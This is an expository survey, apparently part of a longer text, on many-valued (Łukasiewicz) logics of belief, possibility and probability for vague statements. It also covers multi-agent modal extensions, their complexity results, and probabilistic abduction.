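The axiom on truth constants explains what a degree of belief means here. Since c → φ means that φ is at least c true, Anna believes "it is warm" to at least degree 0.2 exactly when she fully believes that it is at least 0.2 true. The average does not satisfy this axiom. When c is 0.6, the average value of 0.6 → warm is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, but the average value of "warm" is 0.48, and 0.6 → 0.48 is 0.88. If the lowest value is used instead of the average, both sides of the axiom are 0.6.

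Logics of belief and knowledge usually add some of the following axioms, whose traditional names are letters and numbers:

- D: ¬B⊥, so that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction;
- 4: Bφ → BBφ, so that she is aware of what she believes;
- 5: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ, so that she is aware of what she doesn't believe;
- T: Bφ → φ, so that what she believes is true.

The logic K45 has axioms 4 and 5, KD45 also has D, and S5 has T, 4 and 5. KD45 is the usual logic of belief and S5 the usual logic of knowledge. For Anna, B(warm) has the value 0.2 and ¬B(warm) has the value 0.8. By axiom 5, she believes to a degree of at least 0.8 that she doesn't believe it is warm.

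Blondeel and colleagues proved that all three logics are complete, even for very simple models with a single set E of worlds that the agent considers possible, whichever world is actual. KD45 requires E to be non-empty, and S5 requires it to contain every world in the model. K45 allows an empty E, in which case the agent believes everything to degree 1. To see why T doesn't suit belief, suppose that it is 12 °C but Anna has wrongly ruled this out. Then B(warm) has the value 0.6 although "it is warm" is only 0.2 true, so T has a value of only 0.6.

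The completeness proof replaces each formula Bφ with a new variable, as we did with Pφ in FP(Ł). The theorems of the modal logic then become an infinite set of assumptions, so the proof needs a finite scale.

Blondeel and colleagues also showed that satisfiability is NP-complete in these logics, as it is without B. If a formula is fully true in some model, it is fully true in a model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols, because for each subformula Bψ we only have to keep one world where ψ takes its lowest value.

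The degrees of B measure how true a statement is at the very least, according to the believer, rather than how confident the believer is in it. B(warm) has the value 0.2 exactly when Anna fully believes that it is at least 0.2 warm and doesn't fully believe that it is at least 0.4 warm. Blondeel and colleagues use such paraphrases to translate every formula of their logic into classical modal logic. So the beliefs are all-or-nothing, and only their content has degrees. If φ is crisp, Bφ can only be 0 or 1. B(heads) is 0 whether the coin is fair or lands heads 99% of the time. Likewise, B(warm) would still be 0.2 if 12 °C had a probability of 0.01.

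### Concluding something from a lack of belief

Blondeel and colleagues use B mainly to define a fuzzy version of autoepistemic logic. Robert Moore developed the original logic in the 1980s to describe an ideal agent who reflects on her own beliefs. She can reason from premises such as "if I don't believe p, then q". She concludes q as long as she has no reason to believe p, and may have to withdraw that conclusion if she learns p.

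Moore defined the beliefs of such an agent as a stable expansion of her premises. This is a set of sentences that contains exactly what follows from the premises together with Bψ for every ψ in the set and ¬Bψ for every ψ outside it. In the 2014 fuzzy version, a stable expansion gives each sentence a degree. We can find one by looking for a set S of valuations such that, when we evaluate B over S, the valuations that make all the premises fully true are exactly those in S.

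In one example, three neighbouring temperature sensors watch for forest fires. They should agree, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they show 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ say that the respective sensor is faulty. The premises are:

- If two readings differ by some amount, at least one of the two sensors is faulty to at least that degree. This gives 0.7 → (e₁ ∨ e₂), 0.4 → (e₂ ∨ e₃) and 0.3 → (e₁ ∨ e₃).
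- A sensor works unless we believe otherwise: ¬Be₁ → ¬e₁, and the same for the others.
- We believe that sensor 2 works: B¬e₂.

The premise ¬Be₁ → ¬e₁ is fully true only if e₁ is no higher than Be₁, which is the lowest value of e₁ anywhere in S. So e₁ has the same value throughout S, and so do e₂ and e₃. Since e₂ is 0, e₁ must be at least 0.7 and e₃ at least 0.4. Higher values would not be stable. If e₁ were 0.8 throughout S, a valuation with e₁ at 0.7 would also satisfy the premises and have to belong to S. Hence we believe to degree 0.7 that sensor 1 is faulty and to degree 0.4 that sensor 3 is.

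B¬e₁ has the value 0.3. If we learn that sensor 1 is completely broken and add e₁ to the premises, B¬e₁ drops to 0. In FP(Ł), by contrast, adding a premise cannot lower a provability degree. As before, 0.7 is the degree to which the sensor is faulty, not a probability, and we have no doubt about that degree.

Blondeel and colleagues also express this kind of reasoning in a logic with ordinary proofs. They use an operator O, meaning "this is all that the agent believes", which Hector Levesque introduced for two-valued logic in 1990. For Bφ to be fully true, φ must be fully true in every world of S. For Oφ to be fully true, φ must also be completely false in every world outside S. S yields a stable expansion exactly when Oφ is fully true, where φ is the conjunction of all the premises, each preceded by Δ. The logic has a complete list of axioms, so we can prove Be₁ ↔ 0.7 from "these premises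 are all that we believe".

### The possibility of a vague statement

Taking the lowest value treats all the worlds in E alike. In *On Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility in a Fuzzy Setting*, a 1994 conference paper, Hájek, Harmancová and colleagues (2013) instead rank worlds by degrees of possibility. They argue that uncertainty requires modal logic, because measures of uncertainty are not truth-functional, and that vagueness requires many-valued logic. A logic for uncertainty about vague statements should therefore be both modal and many-valued.

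They adopt a definition of Zadeh's. For each world, take the smaller of its possibility and the truth value of φ there. The largest of these numbers is the possibility of φ. Suppose that Anna finds 18 °C fully possible, 12 °C possible to degree 0.6 and 24 °C to degree 0.4:

| Temperature | Possibility | Warm | Smaller of the two | Not warm | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
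| 18 °C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 24 °C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both "it is warm" and "it is not warm" have possibility 0.6, so the necessity of "it is warm" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is more than the lowest value of 0.2 because 12 °C is not fully possible.

Hájek and colleagues were mainly interested in comparisons. Their formula for "ψ is at least as possible as φ" is an implication between the two possibilities, so it is fully true exactly when the comparison holds. They showed that we can translate such comparisons into many-valued versions of S5 and KD45, and proved both logics complete. In the S5 version, an extra basic sentence p records how possible each world is, and the possibility of φ becomes ◇(p ∧ φ). In the KD45 version, the degrees of possibility serve as a graded accessibility relation.

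Zadeh's definition assumes that we can compare how possible a temperature is with how warm it would be. It isn't obvious what makes a possibility of 0.4 smaller than a warmth of 0.6. An earlier proposal by Hájek and Harmancová avoids the comparison by recording, for each truth value, how possible it is that the sentence has that value, but it describes Anna's attitude by a function instead of a single degree.

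Necessity can also be extended from crisp to vague statements in several ways. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni, in *Reasoning about uncertainty of fuzzy events*, compare formulas that agree for all crisp sentences but not for vague ones. In Zadeh's version, the necessity of φ is the lowest value of max(1 − π, x) across all worlds, where π is the possibility of a world and x is the truth value of φ there. Replacing this expression with the Łukasiewicz implication, min(1, 1 − π + x), raises the necessity of "it is warm" from 0.4 to 0.6. Hájek and colleagues had considered this alternative and thought it might seem more natural, but it violates the basic modal axiom □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).

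### The average degree of truth

Probability has a more settled extension to vague events. Zadeh proposed in 1968 that the probability of a fuzzy event is its average degree of membership, which for "it is warm" is 0.48. In 1995 Daniele Mundici approached the question from the other direction and asked which conditions a probability of many-valued events should satisfy. He called a function s a state if it gives every event a number from 0 to 1 and meets two conditions:

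- if φ is fully true under every valuation, then s(φ) = 1;
- if φ ⊙ ψ has the value 0 under every valuation, then s(φ ⊕ ψ) = s(φ) + s(ψ).

The strong conjunction of φ and ψ is always 0 when their truth values never add up to more than 1. In that case strong disjunction is plain addition. For crisp events, the two conditions define a finitely additive probability. For vague events in general, they imply that

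s(φ ⊕ ψ) = s(φ) + s(ψ) − s(φ ⊙ ψ).

We can check this for the average by taking "it is warm" for both φ and ψ. In the three worlds, warm ⊕ warm has the values 0.4, 1 and 1, which average 0.7, and warm ⊙ warm has the values 0, 0.2 and 1, which average 0.26. The equation holds because 0.48 + 0.48 − 0.26 = 0.7.

States are not truth-functional, even though the truth values in each world are. With the same numbers as before, if a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.48, then "heads" and "it is warm" have the same degree. But heads ⊙ heads has degree 0.48, while warm ⊙ warm has degree 0.26.

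Mundici's conditions don't mention averages, yet they leave no alternative. Milne, in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, gives a short proof for finitely many truth values. Applied to Anna's example, it runs as follows:

1. Let γ be the crisp sentence "it is warm to exactly degree 0.2", which has probability 0.5. The sentence 0.2 ⊙ γ has the value 0.2 where γ is true and 0 elsewhere.
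2. Five copies of 0.2 ⊙ γ, joined by ⊕, are equivalent to γ, and the sum never exceeds 1 along the way. By additivity, each copy has a fifth of the probability of γ, or 0.1.
3. "It is warm to exactly degree 0.6" has probability 0.3. Three fifths of this is 0.18.
4. "It is warm to degree 1" has probability 0.2 and contributes all of it.
5. "It is warm" is equivalent to the strong disjunction of these three parts, so its probability is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.48.

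So once Anna has probabilities for the crisp sentences about how warm it is, additivity determines her degree of belief in the vague sentence. Jeff Paris proved that, with finitely many basic sentences and truth values, every state is a weighted average over valuations. Tomáš Kroupa and Giovanni Panti independently extended the result to all states, with an integral in place of the sum.

### A logic for the probability of vague events

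Flaminio and Godo (2007), in *A logic for reasoning about the probability of fuzzy events*, turned states into a two-layer logic. The lower layer is a Łukasiewicz logic with finitely many truth values, and the upper layer is the usual one with infinitely many. The logic keeps FP2, FP3 and the rule of necessitation from FP(Ł). In the additivity axiom, strong connectives replace the classical "and" and "or":

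P(φ ⊕ ψ) ↔ ((Pφ → P(φ ⊙ ψ)) → Pψ).

All the connectives inside P, including implication, are now many-valued. Each step of the graded proof about rain and wet ground is still valid, so the same bounds hold for vague statements such as "it is warm" and "if it is warm, the café is busy".

Hájek had already proposed a logic for the probability of vague events in his 1998 book, with two kinds of models. A weak model can use any state, while a strong model has a weight for each world, and the probability of a formula is the weighted average of its truth values. Flaminio and Godo proved that their logic is complete for finite theories with respect to both kinds. The proof for weak models follows the one for FP(Ł), since a Łukasiewicz logic with finitely many truth values is locally finite. To turn a weak model into a strong one, they use the fact that each valuation has a formula that is fully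 true under it and completely false under all others. They take the state's value for that formula as the weight of the valuation.

Completeness for FP(Ł, Ł) took much longer to prove because its lower layer, which has infinitely many truth values, isn't locally finite. A proof from 2008 needed models with hyperreal probabilities, and one from 2019 relied on a lemma that turned out to be false. Flaminio (2021) proved in *On standard completeness and finite model property for a probabilistic logic* that a formula is provable in FP(Ł, Ł) exactly when it is fully true for every real-valued state.

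Flaminio's proof starts with an unprovable formula and a hyperreal model in which it is not fully true. The formula mentions finitely many events, and by McNaughton's theorem the truth value of each is a piecewise linear function. We can therefore divide the space of valuations into finitely many cells on which all these functions are linear. The probabilities of the events then depend only on weights attached to the corners of the cells. Flaminio replaces these hyperreal weights with real numbers that preserve the relevant sums and comparisons. These numbers can be rational, so every unprovable formula fails in a model with finitely many worlds and rational weights.

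Flaminio also points out that many-valued events behave like bounded random variables (numerical quantities that depend on chance), and that the state of an event is its expected value. We could therefore use the same logic to reason about how full a water tank will be on average, which involves neither vagueness nor belief. Completeness shows that the axioms describe averages correctly, but not that an average is the right measure of belief in a vague statement.

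### Bets that pay by degrees

Milne's answer relies on bets. Anna's earlier tickets on rain paid the truth value of the sentence, 1 or 0, and Milne applies the same rule to vague sentences. A ticket on "it is warm" pays 0.2 at 12 °C, 0.6 at 18 °C and 1 at 24 °C.

Suppose Anna is willing to sell a ticket on "it is warm" for 0.48 and one on "it is not warm" for 0.4. Someone who buys both pays her 0.88. The two truth values add up to 1 at any temperature, so she pays out 1 and loses 0.12.

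To prove that additivity is necessary for avoiding such losses, Milne considers bets on φ, ψ, φ ⊙ ψ and φ ⊕ ψ. Let x, y and z be the truth values of φ, ψ and φ ⊙ ψ. The total gain from the four bets is a weighted average of what they would bring in the four classical cases:

| Classical case | Weight |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | z |
| only φ true | x − z |
| only ψ true | y − z |
| neither true | 1 − x − y + z |

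If the bets lose money in all four classical cases, any average of these losses is also a loss. Conversely, bets that lose in every possible case also lose in the classical cases, since these are among the possible ones. The prices that guarantee a loss are therefore those that violate additivity, as in the classical argument.

If prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss, because each price equals the bet's expected payment and the expected gain from every bet is therefore 0. Paris in 2001 and Mundici in 2006 had already proved results of this kind, using methods that Milne calls horrifyingly technical.

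Milne concludes that Zadeh's average is the only way to define the probability of a vague statement. This is true if tickets pay the degree of truth, but other tickets have other fair prices:

| A ticket on "it is warm" pays | Fair price for Anna |
|---|---|
| its degree of truth | 0.48 |
| 1 if it is at least 0.6 true, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 if it is fully true, otherwise 0 | 0.2 |

The lowest value can also be interpreted in terms of bets, since 0.2 is the most that Anna can pay for Milne's ticket without risking a loss. To settle a bet on Milne's terms, the parties must first agree to what degree each temperature counts as warm, so they are betting on the temperature with an agreed scale of payments. The argument supports the average as a measure of belief only if we have another reason to think that what matters to an agent varies in proportion to the degree of truth.

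Conditional bets raise a further problem. In Milne's version, a bet on φ given ψ counts only to the degree that ψ is true. The fair price is then the average of the product of the two truth values, divided by the average truth value of ψ. As a result, the probability that it is warm, given that it is warm, is about 0.68 instead of 1. The average of the squared truth values is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.328, which is divided by the average truth value, 0.48. Learning that it is warm makes the higher temperatures more probable, but doesn't exclude 12 °C, which is still slightly warm.

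Replacing the product with another conjunction creates worse problems. With strong conjunction, the probability of "it is warm" given itself is 0.26/0.48, or about 0.54, and that of "it is not warm" is 0, so the two probabilities don't add up to 1. Milne notes that only the product makes conditional probabilities obey the axioms. Flaminio and Godo report that researchers disagree about the right definition of conditional probability. In their sketch of a conditional logic, they take conditional probability as basic and make a condition certain given itself only if it is crisp.

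### Expected truth and its rivals

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2010 that a degree of belief is an expected truth value. This gives the natural answer in two simple cases. If a sentence is crisp, its expected truth value is its probability. If Anna knows that it is 18 °C, her degree of belief that it is warm is 0.6, the sentence's degree of truth. If she is unsure of the temperature, her degree of belief is the average of the sentence's degrees of truth at the possible temperatures, weighted by how probable she thinks each temperature is.

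According to Smith, the more strongly we believe a sentence, the stronger our tendency to act as if it were true. Suppose Anna would leave her coat at home if it were warm. She may hesitate because it could be cold outside, or because she knows it is only fairly warm. Both reasons can weaken her tendency to leave the coat behind, so it makes sense to measure them on one scale.

Stephen Schiffer argued in 2000 that partial belief arising from vagueness is a different kind from ordinary partial belief, which comes from uncertainty. He imagined somebody watching as a man's hairs are plucked out one by one. At some point she half believes that the man is bald. She can see his head clearly, so she isn't missing any information. Schiffer called her state a vague partial belief. The two kinds also combine differently. If she half believes, in the vague sense, that the man is bald and half believes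 that he is thin, she may also half believe that he is both. But if she half believes that each of two independent coins landed heads, she should believe only to degree 0.25 that both did.

Expected truth gives both results. The observer knows all the relevant facts, so she assigns probability 1 to a single world, where the weak conjunction of two statements that are each 0.5 true is also 0.5 true. For the coins, the conjunction is true in one of four equally probable worlds, so its expected truth value is 0.25. The same rule covers mixed sentences such as "The man is bald and the coin landed heads", which is 0.5 true if the coin landed heads and 0 otherwise. If the coin is fair, she should believe this sentence to degree 0.25. A theory with two separate kinds of belief needs an extra rule for such sentences.

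For an agent who knows all the facts, degrees of belief are therefore truth-functional. The proposal that Hájek rejected still fails, because degrees of belief are no longer truth-functional once the agent is unsure how a coin landed.

One might object that a degree of 0.5 hides an important difference, since Anna can find out more about the coin but not about the man's baldness. A defender of expected truth can reply that the difference appears in Anna's other beliefs. If "and" is read as weak conjunction, she believes "the man is bald and not bald" to degree 0.5, but "the coin landed heads and didn't land heads" to degree 0. She is also certain that "the man is bald" is exactly 0.5 true, and that "the coin landed heads" is either fully true or fully false.

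Hartry Field, also in 2000, denied that degrees of belief in a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. He thought that if we are certain a man is a borderline case of baldness, we should have little confidence that he is bald and little confidence that he isn't. For Field, the degree of belief in φ is the probability that φ is determinately true. If we take "determinately true" to mean "fully true", we can write this as PΔφ. Anna then believes "it is warm" to degree 0.2 and "it is not warm" to degree 0. The formula resembles P□φ, the probability that φ is known, and the degrees can add up to less than 1 for a similar reason.

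With these degrees, Anna would sell both of Milne's tickets for a total of 0.2 and have to pay out 1, losing 0.8. But a follower of Field need not accept these tickets as a measure of belief, and could insist on tickets that pay only if a statement is fully true.

Decisions are a better test. Suppose Anna knows the temperature. "It is warm" is not fully true at either 12 °C or 18 °C, so PΔ(warm) is 0 in both cases. Yet she has more reason at 18 °C to leave her coat at home, and the expected truth values of 0.2 and 0.6 reflect this. Field's approach is more plausible as an account of what we are prepared to assert. At 18 °C, Anna might well refuse to say either that it is warm or that it isn't.

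## Agents that reason about knowledge, actions and other agents

A bidder at an auction wants to know what her rival knows and how he will respond to a high bid. FP(Ł) has no operators for knowledge or action, and all its formulas describe a single probability measure. It therefore can't represent two people with different degrees of belief, or an action that changes a probability. The logics for belief functions and lower probability added knowledge, but only for one agent. In 2025 and 2026, logicians added actions and more agents.

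### A probability measure for every world

Majer and Sedlár took the first step in 2025 by combining FP(Ł) with a modal version of Łukasiewicz logic. In the same year, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár studied a richer language, which also has the multiplication and division of ŁΠ½. Their models consist of:

- a set of worlds;
- an accessibility relation for each agent or action, which links a world to the worlds that the agent can't tell apart from it, or to the possible outcomes of the action;
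- a collection of sets of worlds that count as events;
- a probability measure on these events for each world.

The value of Pφ in a world is the probability of φ under that world's measure. If a is an action, [a]Φ has the lowest value that Φ takes in any outcome of a, and ⟨a⟩Φ has the highest (strictly, the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound). The connectives combine values within each world, as before. Event formulas are still purely classical.

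In the warehouse example from the section on conditional belief, the robot finds the correct item with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. The model has two worlds for the time before the robot sets out, one with the light on and one with it off. Four more worlds, for the time after it returns, cover the combinations of light on or off and correct or wrong item. Let P(item) be the probability that the robot returns with the correct item. Flipping the switch leads from one starting world to the other, so the formulas have these values:

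| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| P(item) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| [flip]P(item) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P(item) → [flip]P(item) | 0.4 | 1 |
| P(item) ↔ [flip]P(item) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first implication means that flipping the switch doesn't lower the chance of success much. It is fully true if the light is off, but true only to degree 0.4 if the light is on, because flipping the switch then lowers the chance by 0.6. The biconditional means that flipping the switch doesn't raise or lower the chance much.

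The same model can describe ignorance instead of action. If Anna doesn't know whether the light is on, she can't tell the two starting worlds apart. With K as her accessibility operator, KP(item) has the value 0.2, the lower probability of success, and ¬K¬P(item) has the value 0.8, the upper probability. We could instead choose a single probability for the light being on, as with the black and yellow balls in the urn, but Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár point out that this would express more information than we seem to have about her.

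The formula KP(item) ↔ ¬K¬P(item) measures how certain Anna is about the probability. Its value is 1 minus the width of her range, which is 0.4 here. Ben can see the light, so his range has zero width and the value is 1. An implication between two such formulas compares how certain two agents are. "Ben is not much more certain than Anna" has the value 0.4, and "Anna is not much more certain than Ben" has the value 1.

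With multiplication, the language can also describe a series of chance events in which each probability depends on the previous event. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy with probability 0.4, and a rainy day is followed by another with probability 0.6. If ⟨rain⟩ leads to the world where tomorrow is rainy, P(rain) • ⟨rain⟩P(rain) has the value 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the probability that the next two days are both rainy. The language can therefore describe finite Markov chains, systems that move between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

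### Knowing a fact and knowing its probability

*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) allows operators for knowledge and action in both layers and gives each agent a separate probability measure in each world. P_A(φ) and P_B(φ) are the probabilities that Anna and Ben give to φ. Objective probability, which can still be written P, is formally the measure of one more agent.

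In event formulas, the operators are two-valued, like the □ of classical modal logic, so K_Aφ means Anna knows φ, and [a]φ means φ is true in every outcome of a. In the upper layer, both operators take the lowest value, as before.

The order of two operators can matter even among events. Suppose the robot has brought the correct item in a closed box. Then [open]K_B(item) is true, because Ben will know the item is correct after he opens the box, but K_B[open](item) is false, because he doesn't yet know what he will find.

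As we have seen, the order of P and a knowledge operator matters. P(K_B item) is the probability that the robot will bring the correct item and Ben will know it. K_B P(item) is the lowest probability of success compatible with what Ben knows now. Suppose the light is on and the robot carries the item in either a closed box that nobody opens or a glass box.

| | P(K item) | K P(item) | Certainty about the probability |
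|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, closed box | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ben, glass box | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Anna, glass box | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a closed box, Ben knows the exact probability of success but will never know whether the robot succeeded. Anna, with a glass box, is unsure of the probability but will recognise the correct item if it arrives.

To express that Anna's range is at most 0.2 wide, we need 0.8 → (K_A P(item) ↔ ¬K_A¬P(item)), because the value of the biconditional is 1 minus the width of the range. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár's version mistakenly has 0.2 in place of 0.8, which allows a range up to 0.8 wide.

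### A bidding agent

In one of their examples, an automated bidder has to decide whether to place a high bid. The decision depends on how probable she finds it that her rival knows the item is rare. Call the bidders Anna and Ben again, and suppose that Anna considers three cases:

| Case | Anna's probability | The item is rare | Ben knows that it is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, and Ben has recognised it | 0.55 | true | true |
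| Rare, but Ben can't tell | 0.25 | true | false |
| Common, but Ben can't tell | 0.2 | false | false |

Ben can't distinguish the last two cases, so he doesn't know in either of them that the item is rare. P_A(rare) is 0.8, but P_A(K_B rare) is 0.55. The formula 0.7 → P_A(K_B rare), which means "the probability that Ben knows is not much less than 0.7", has the value 0.85. With Δ in front, the formula has the value 0.

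Anna also wants to know whether a high bid would make Ben fold. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár use P_A([high]folds) for the probability, in her view, that he will fold after a high bid. This works if each world settles how Ben would respond. But suppose his response is partly random, and he would fold with probability 0.9. Then in every world a high bid has a possible outcome in which he doesn't fold, so [high]folds is false in every world and P_A([high]folds) has the value 0. The action operators specify which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are, so the probabilities have to come from a measure, as the robot's chance of success did. If Anna's measure after the bid gives "Ben folds" a probability of 0.9, then [high]P_A(folds) has the value 0.9.

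In another example, Anna makes a bid that reveals something about her hand. As far as she knows, Ben now assigns a probability of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8 to her hand being strong. K_A P_B(strong) then has the value 0.5, the lowest of the three. If the probability Ben actually assigns is 0.6, P_B(strong) → K_A P_B(strong) has the value 0.9, because 0.6 is only 0.1 above that minimum.

### Beliefs about degrees of belief

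The language can express what Anna knows about Ben's degrees of belief, but not how probable she finds them, because it doesn't allow one P inside another. For example, it can't express that she finds it more probable that Ben's degree of belief is 0.8 than that it is 0.5. Similarly, it can express what she knows about her own degree of belief in p, but not how probable she finds it that this degree is at least 0.7.

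K_A P_A(p) is the lowest degree of belief in p that Anna might have, for all she knows. It can be lower than her actual degree, because her measure may differ between worlds that she can't tell apart. She might believe p to degree 0.7 without being able to rule out that she believes it only to degree 0.4. If we want Anna to know her own degree of belief, we can assume

K_A(P_A(p) → K_A P_A(p)),

which is fully true exactly when P_A(p) has the same value in all the worlds that she can't distinguish from the actual one. This resembles axiom 4 from the previous section, by which an agent is aware of what she believes. The logic itself does not require it.

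Nesting is banned here for a different reason than in FP(Ł), where upper-layer formulas had no values in individual worlds. Now Δ(0.7 → P_A(p)) is true in some worlds and false in others, so it defines a set of worlds. A measure could give this set a probability if it counted as an event. Game theorists who study players' beliefs about one another's beliefs use models with an extra condition that guarantees such sets are events. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár omitted the condition in 2025 because they wanted to measure only classical events, for which simpler models are enough.

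Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already allowed nesting in 1994, when they added knowledge operators to the two-valued logic of probability inequalities. Their language has no layers, so it can express, for example, that if Ben assigns a probability of at most ½ to Anna's knowing that her own probability for p is at least ⅔, then Ben knows q. Each agent again has a measure in each world, and the collection of events may vary too. If a sentence picks out a set of worlds that isn't an event, they use the largest probability of any event contained in that set.

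| Statement | Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár | Fagin and Halpern |
|---|---|---|
| Anna gives a probability of at least 0.7 to Ben's knowing p | yes | yes |
| Anna's probability for p is not much higher than Ben's (true to a degree) | yes | no |
| Anna and Ben find p equally probable | yes | only for a stated probability |
| Ben probably thinks that p is improbable, in Anna's view | no | yes |

The third limitation arises because each of Fagin and Halpern's inequalities may mention only one agent's probabilities. A two-valued logic could remove it by allowing both agents' probabilities in one inequality, so the limitation doesn't come from having two truth values. The second limitation is a real difference between the approaches. But for an agent who must guess what others think of her, nesting probabilities is probably more useful than making graded comparisons.

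### How hard it is to reason in these logics

Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár proved that computing the value of a formula in a given finite model takes time polynomial in the size of the formula and the model, including the model's list of events. It is harder to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning fully true in some world of some model. Majer and Sedlár had translated their basic logic into modal Łukasiewicz logic to show that it is decidable. But the translation can make formulas much longer, so it didn't settle how hard the problem is.

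For the full languages of 2025 and 2026, the problem is PSPACE-complete over finitely branching models. In these models, each action has finitely many possible outcomes in any world, and each agent considers finitely many worlds possible. It can't be easier than this in the 2026 logic, because an event formula φ is satisfiable exactly when P_A(φ) is, and satisfiability in the modal logic of events is already PSPACE-complete. The proof that it is no harder describes a procedure that saves memory by building a model one path at a time:

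1. Start with a world where the formula has to be fully true, and create further worlds as the operators require them.
2. In each world, write down the polynomial inequalities that the values of the formulas must satisfy.
3. Check that some probability measure yields the required values for the atoms. As in FP(Ł), a measure with few positive weights is enough.
4. Once a world has passed the check, delete it and go on to the next.

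The restriction on models is needed because some formulas are satisfiable only if an action has infinitely many outcomes. Majer and Sedlár had found that

Δ⟨a⟩P(p) → ⟨a⟩ΔP(p)

is fully true in every finite model but not in every infinite one. Suppose that a robot searches for some whole number of minutes, with no upper limit, and that after n minutes it has found the item with probability n/(n + 1). The possible outcomes of the search then have the probabilities ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. The least upper bound of these numbers is 1, so Δ⟨search⟩P(found) has the value 1. But no single outcome makes success certain, so ⟨search⟩ΔP(found) has the value 0. The negation of the whole implication is therefore satisfiable, though only in a model with infinitely many worlds. With finitely many outcomes, one of them would attain the highest value.

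If the logic drops multiplication and division, along with Δ, which is defined using division, then every satisfiable formula has a finite model and the PSPACE result covers all models. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár know of no proof that satisfiability is even decidable for the full logic over all models. Fagin and Halpern's logics don't have this difficulty with infinite models, but deciding validity in some of them is EXPTIME-complete, which means it takes exponential time in the worst case.

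Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár also found two kinds of rules for which satisfiability takes only polynomial time. One kind uses only operators that take the lowest value in the upper layer. An example is the rule

[reveal]P_B(strong) → [reveal]K_A P_B(strong),

which compares the lowest degree of belief that Ben might have after Anna's revealing bid with the lowest that she will then consider possible. The other kind uses operators that take the highest value, with tighter limits on negation.

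The speed comes from the fact that, in Łukasiewicz logic, a strong disjunction of two or more parts is fully true if each part has the value ½. The rule (Φ ⊙ Ψ) → Χ is equivalent to such a disjunction, ¬Φ ⊕ ¬Ψ ⊕ Χ. So, apart from complications due to the modal operators, only statements that we assume outright can cause a conflict. We use these statements to strike out the parts of rules that they refute. If a rule shrinks to a single part, we add that part to the outright statements and repeat. If no contradiction appears, the whole set is satisfiable, because we can give the value ½ to whatever remains open.

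This speed comes with limits on what the rules can express. P can apply only to a basic sentence with operators in front of it, such as K_B rare. The rules can't express the probability of a conjunction or a disjunction, so additivity, the central law of probability, plays almost no part. They also can't express exact thresholds such as "at least 0.7". They can express "flipping the switch doesn't raise the chance of success much", but not the same sentence with "lower" in place of "raise".

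### Explaining an observed frequency

An agent may also want to infer an explanation for what it observes, which is called abduction. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2025), in *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic*, studied abduction for vague statements such as "the lift is loaded", where an explanation limits the degrees of truth of other statements. In their 2026 work on the town with cold and rainy days, discussed in the section on conditional belief, Flaminio and colleagues moved from degrees of truth to probabilities.

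Their abduction problems consist of a theory, an observation, a list of events that an explanation may mention, and a list of permitted values, such as whole percentages. A sufficient explanation limits the probabilities of some listed events. As before, it must be consistent with what we know and imply the observation. A full explanation specifies a complete probability distribution and need not keep to the listed events.

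In the weather example, we want to explain why at least 20% of days were both cold and rainy. It is sufficient to assume that at least 40% of days were warm. Let w be the share of warm days and b the share of days that were both sunny and warm. Then:

- cold days have the share 1.5w;
- rainy days have a share greater than b, since they were more common than sunny days;
- days that were cold or rainy have the share 2b.

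The share of days that were both cold and rainy is therefore greater than 1.5w + b − 2b, or 1.5w − b. Since b is at most w, this is at least 0.5w, which is at least 20% if w is at least 40%. Assuming only that w is at least 39% would not guarantee the result. The explanations by Flaminio and colleagues also restrict how common sunny days were, which is unnecessary.

A full explanation could be that 30% of days were sunny, warm and dry, 10% were warm and dry but not sunny, 40% were cold and rainy, and 20% were cold and dry. Among sufficient explanations, Flaminio and colleagues prefer those that assume no more than necessary. Among full ones, they prefer those with higher entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Changing the last two figures to 31% and 29% would therefore improve this explanation.

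Their main results concern the difficulty of two questions:

| | Sufficient explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an explanation? | DP-complete | polynomial time |
| Does an explanation exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

DP problems combine a question in NP with one in coNP. Here the NP question is whether the proposed explanation is consistent with the theory, and the coNP question is whether the explanation and the theory together imply the observation. Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is larger than NP, covers problems in which we have to guess an answer and then solve such a question to check it. Full explanations are easier to check because they leave only one probability measure, so we can calculate with it directly. But they can be extremely long, and the NP result applies only to explanations of limited length.

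For some restricted theories, it is easy to find out whether a sufficient explanation exists. Consider two rules about the traffic in a town:

- If black ice or thick fog occurs on at least 40% of days, accidents happen on at least half of all days.
- If accidents or snowdrifts occur on at least two days in seven, traffic jams happen on at least one day in seven.

We can explain the weekly traffic jams by assuming thick fog on at least 40% of days. Since each rule leads from one condition to one result, we only need to test the possible assumptions one at a time, which takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a full explanation exists is harder and remains NP-complete for these theories.

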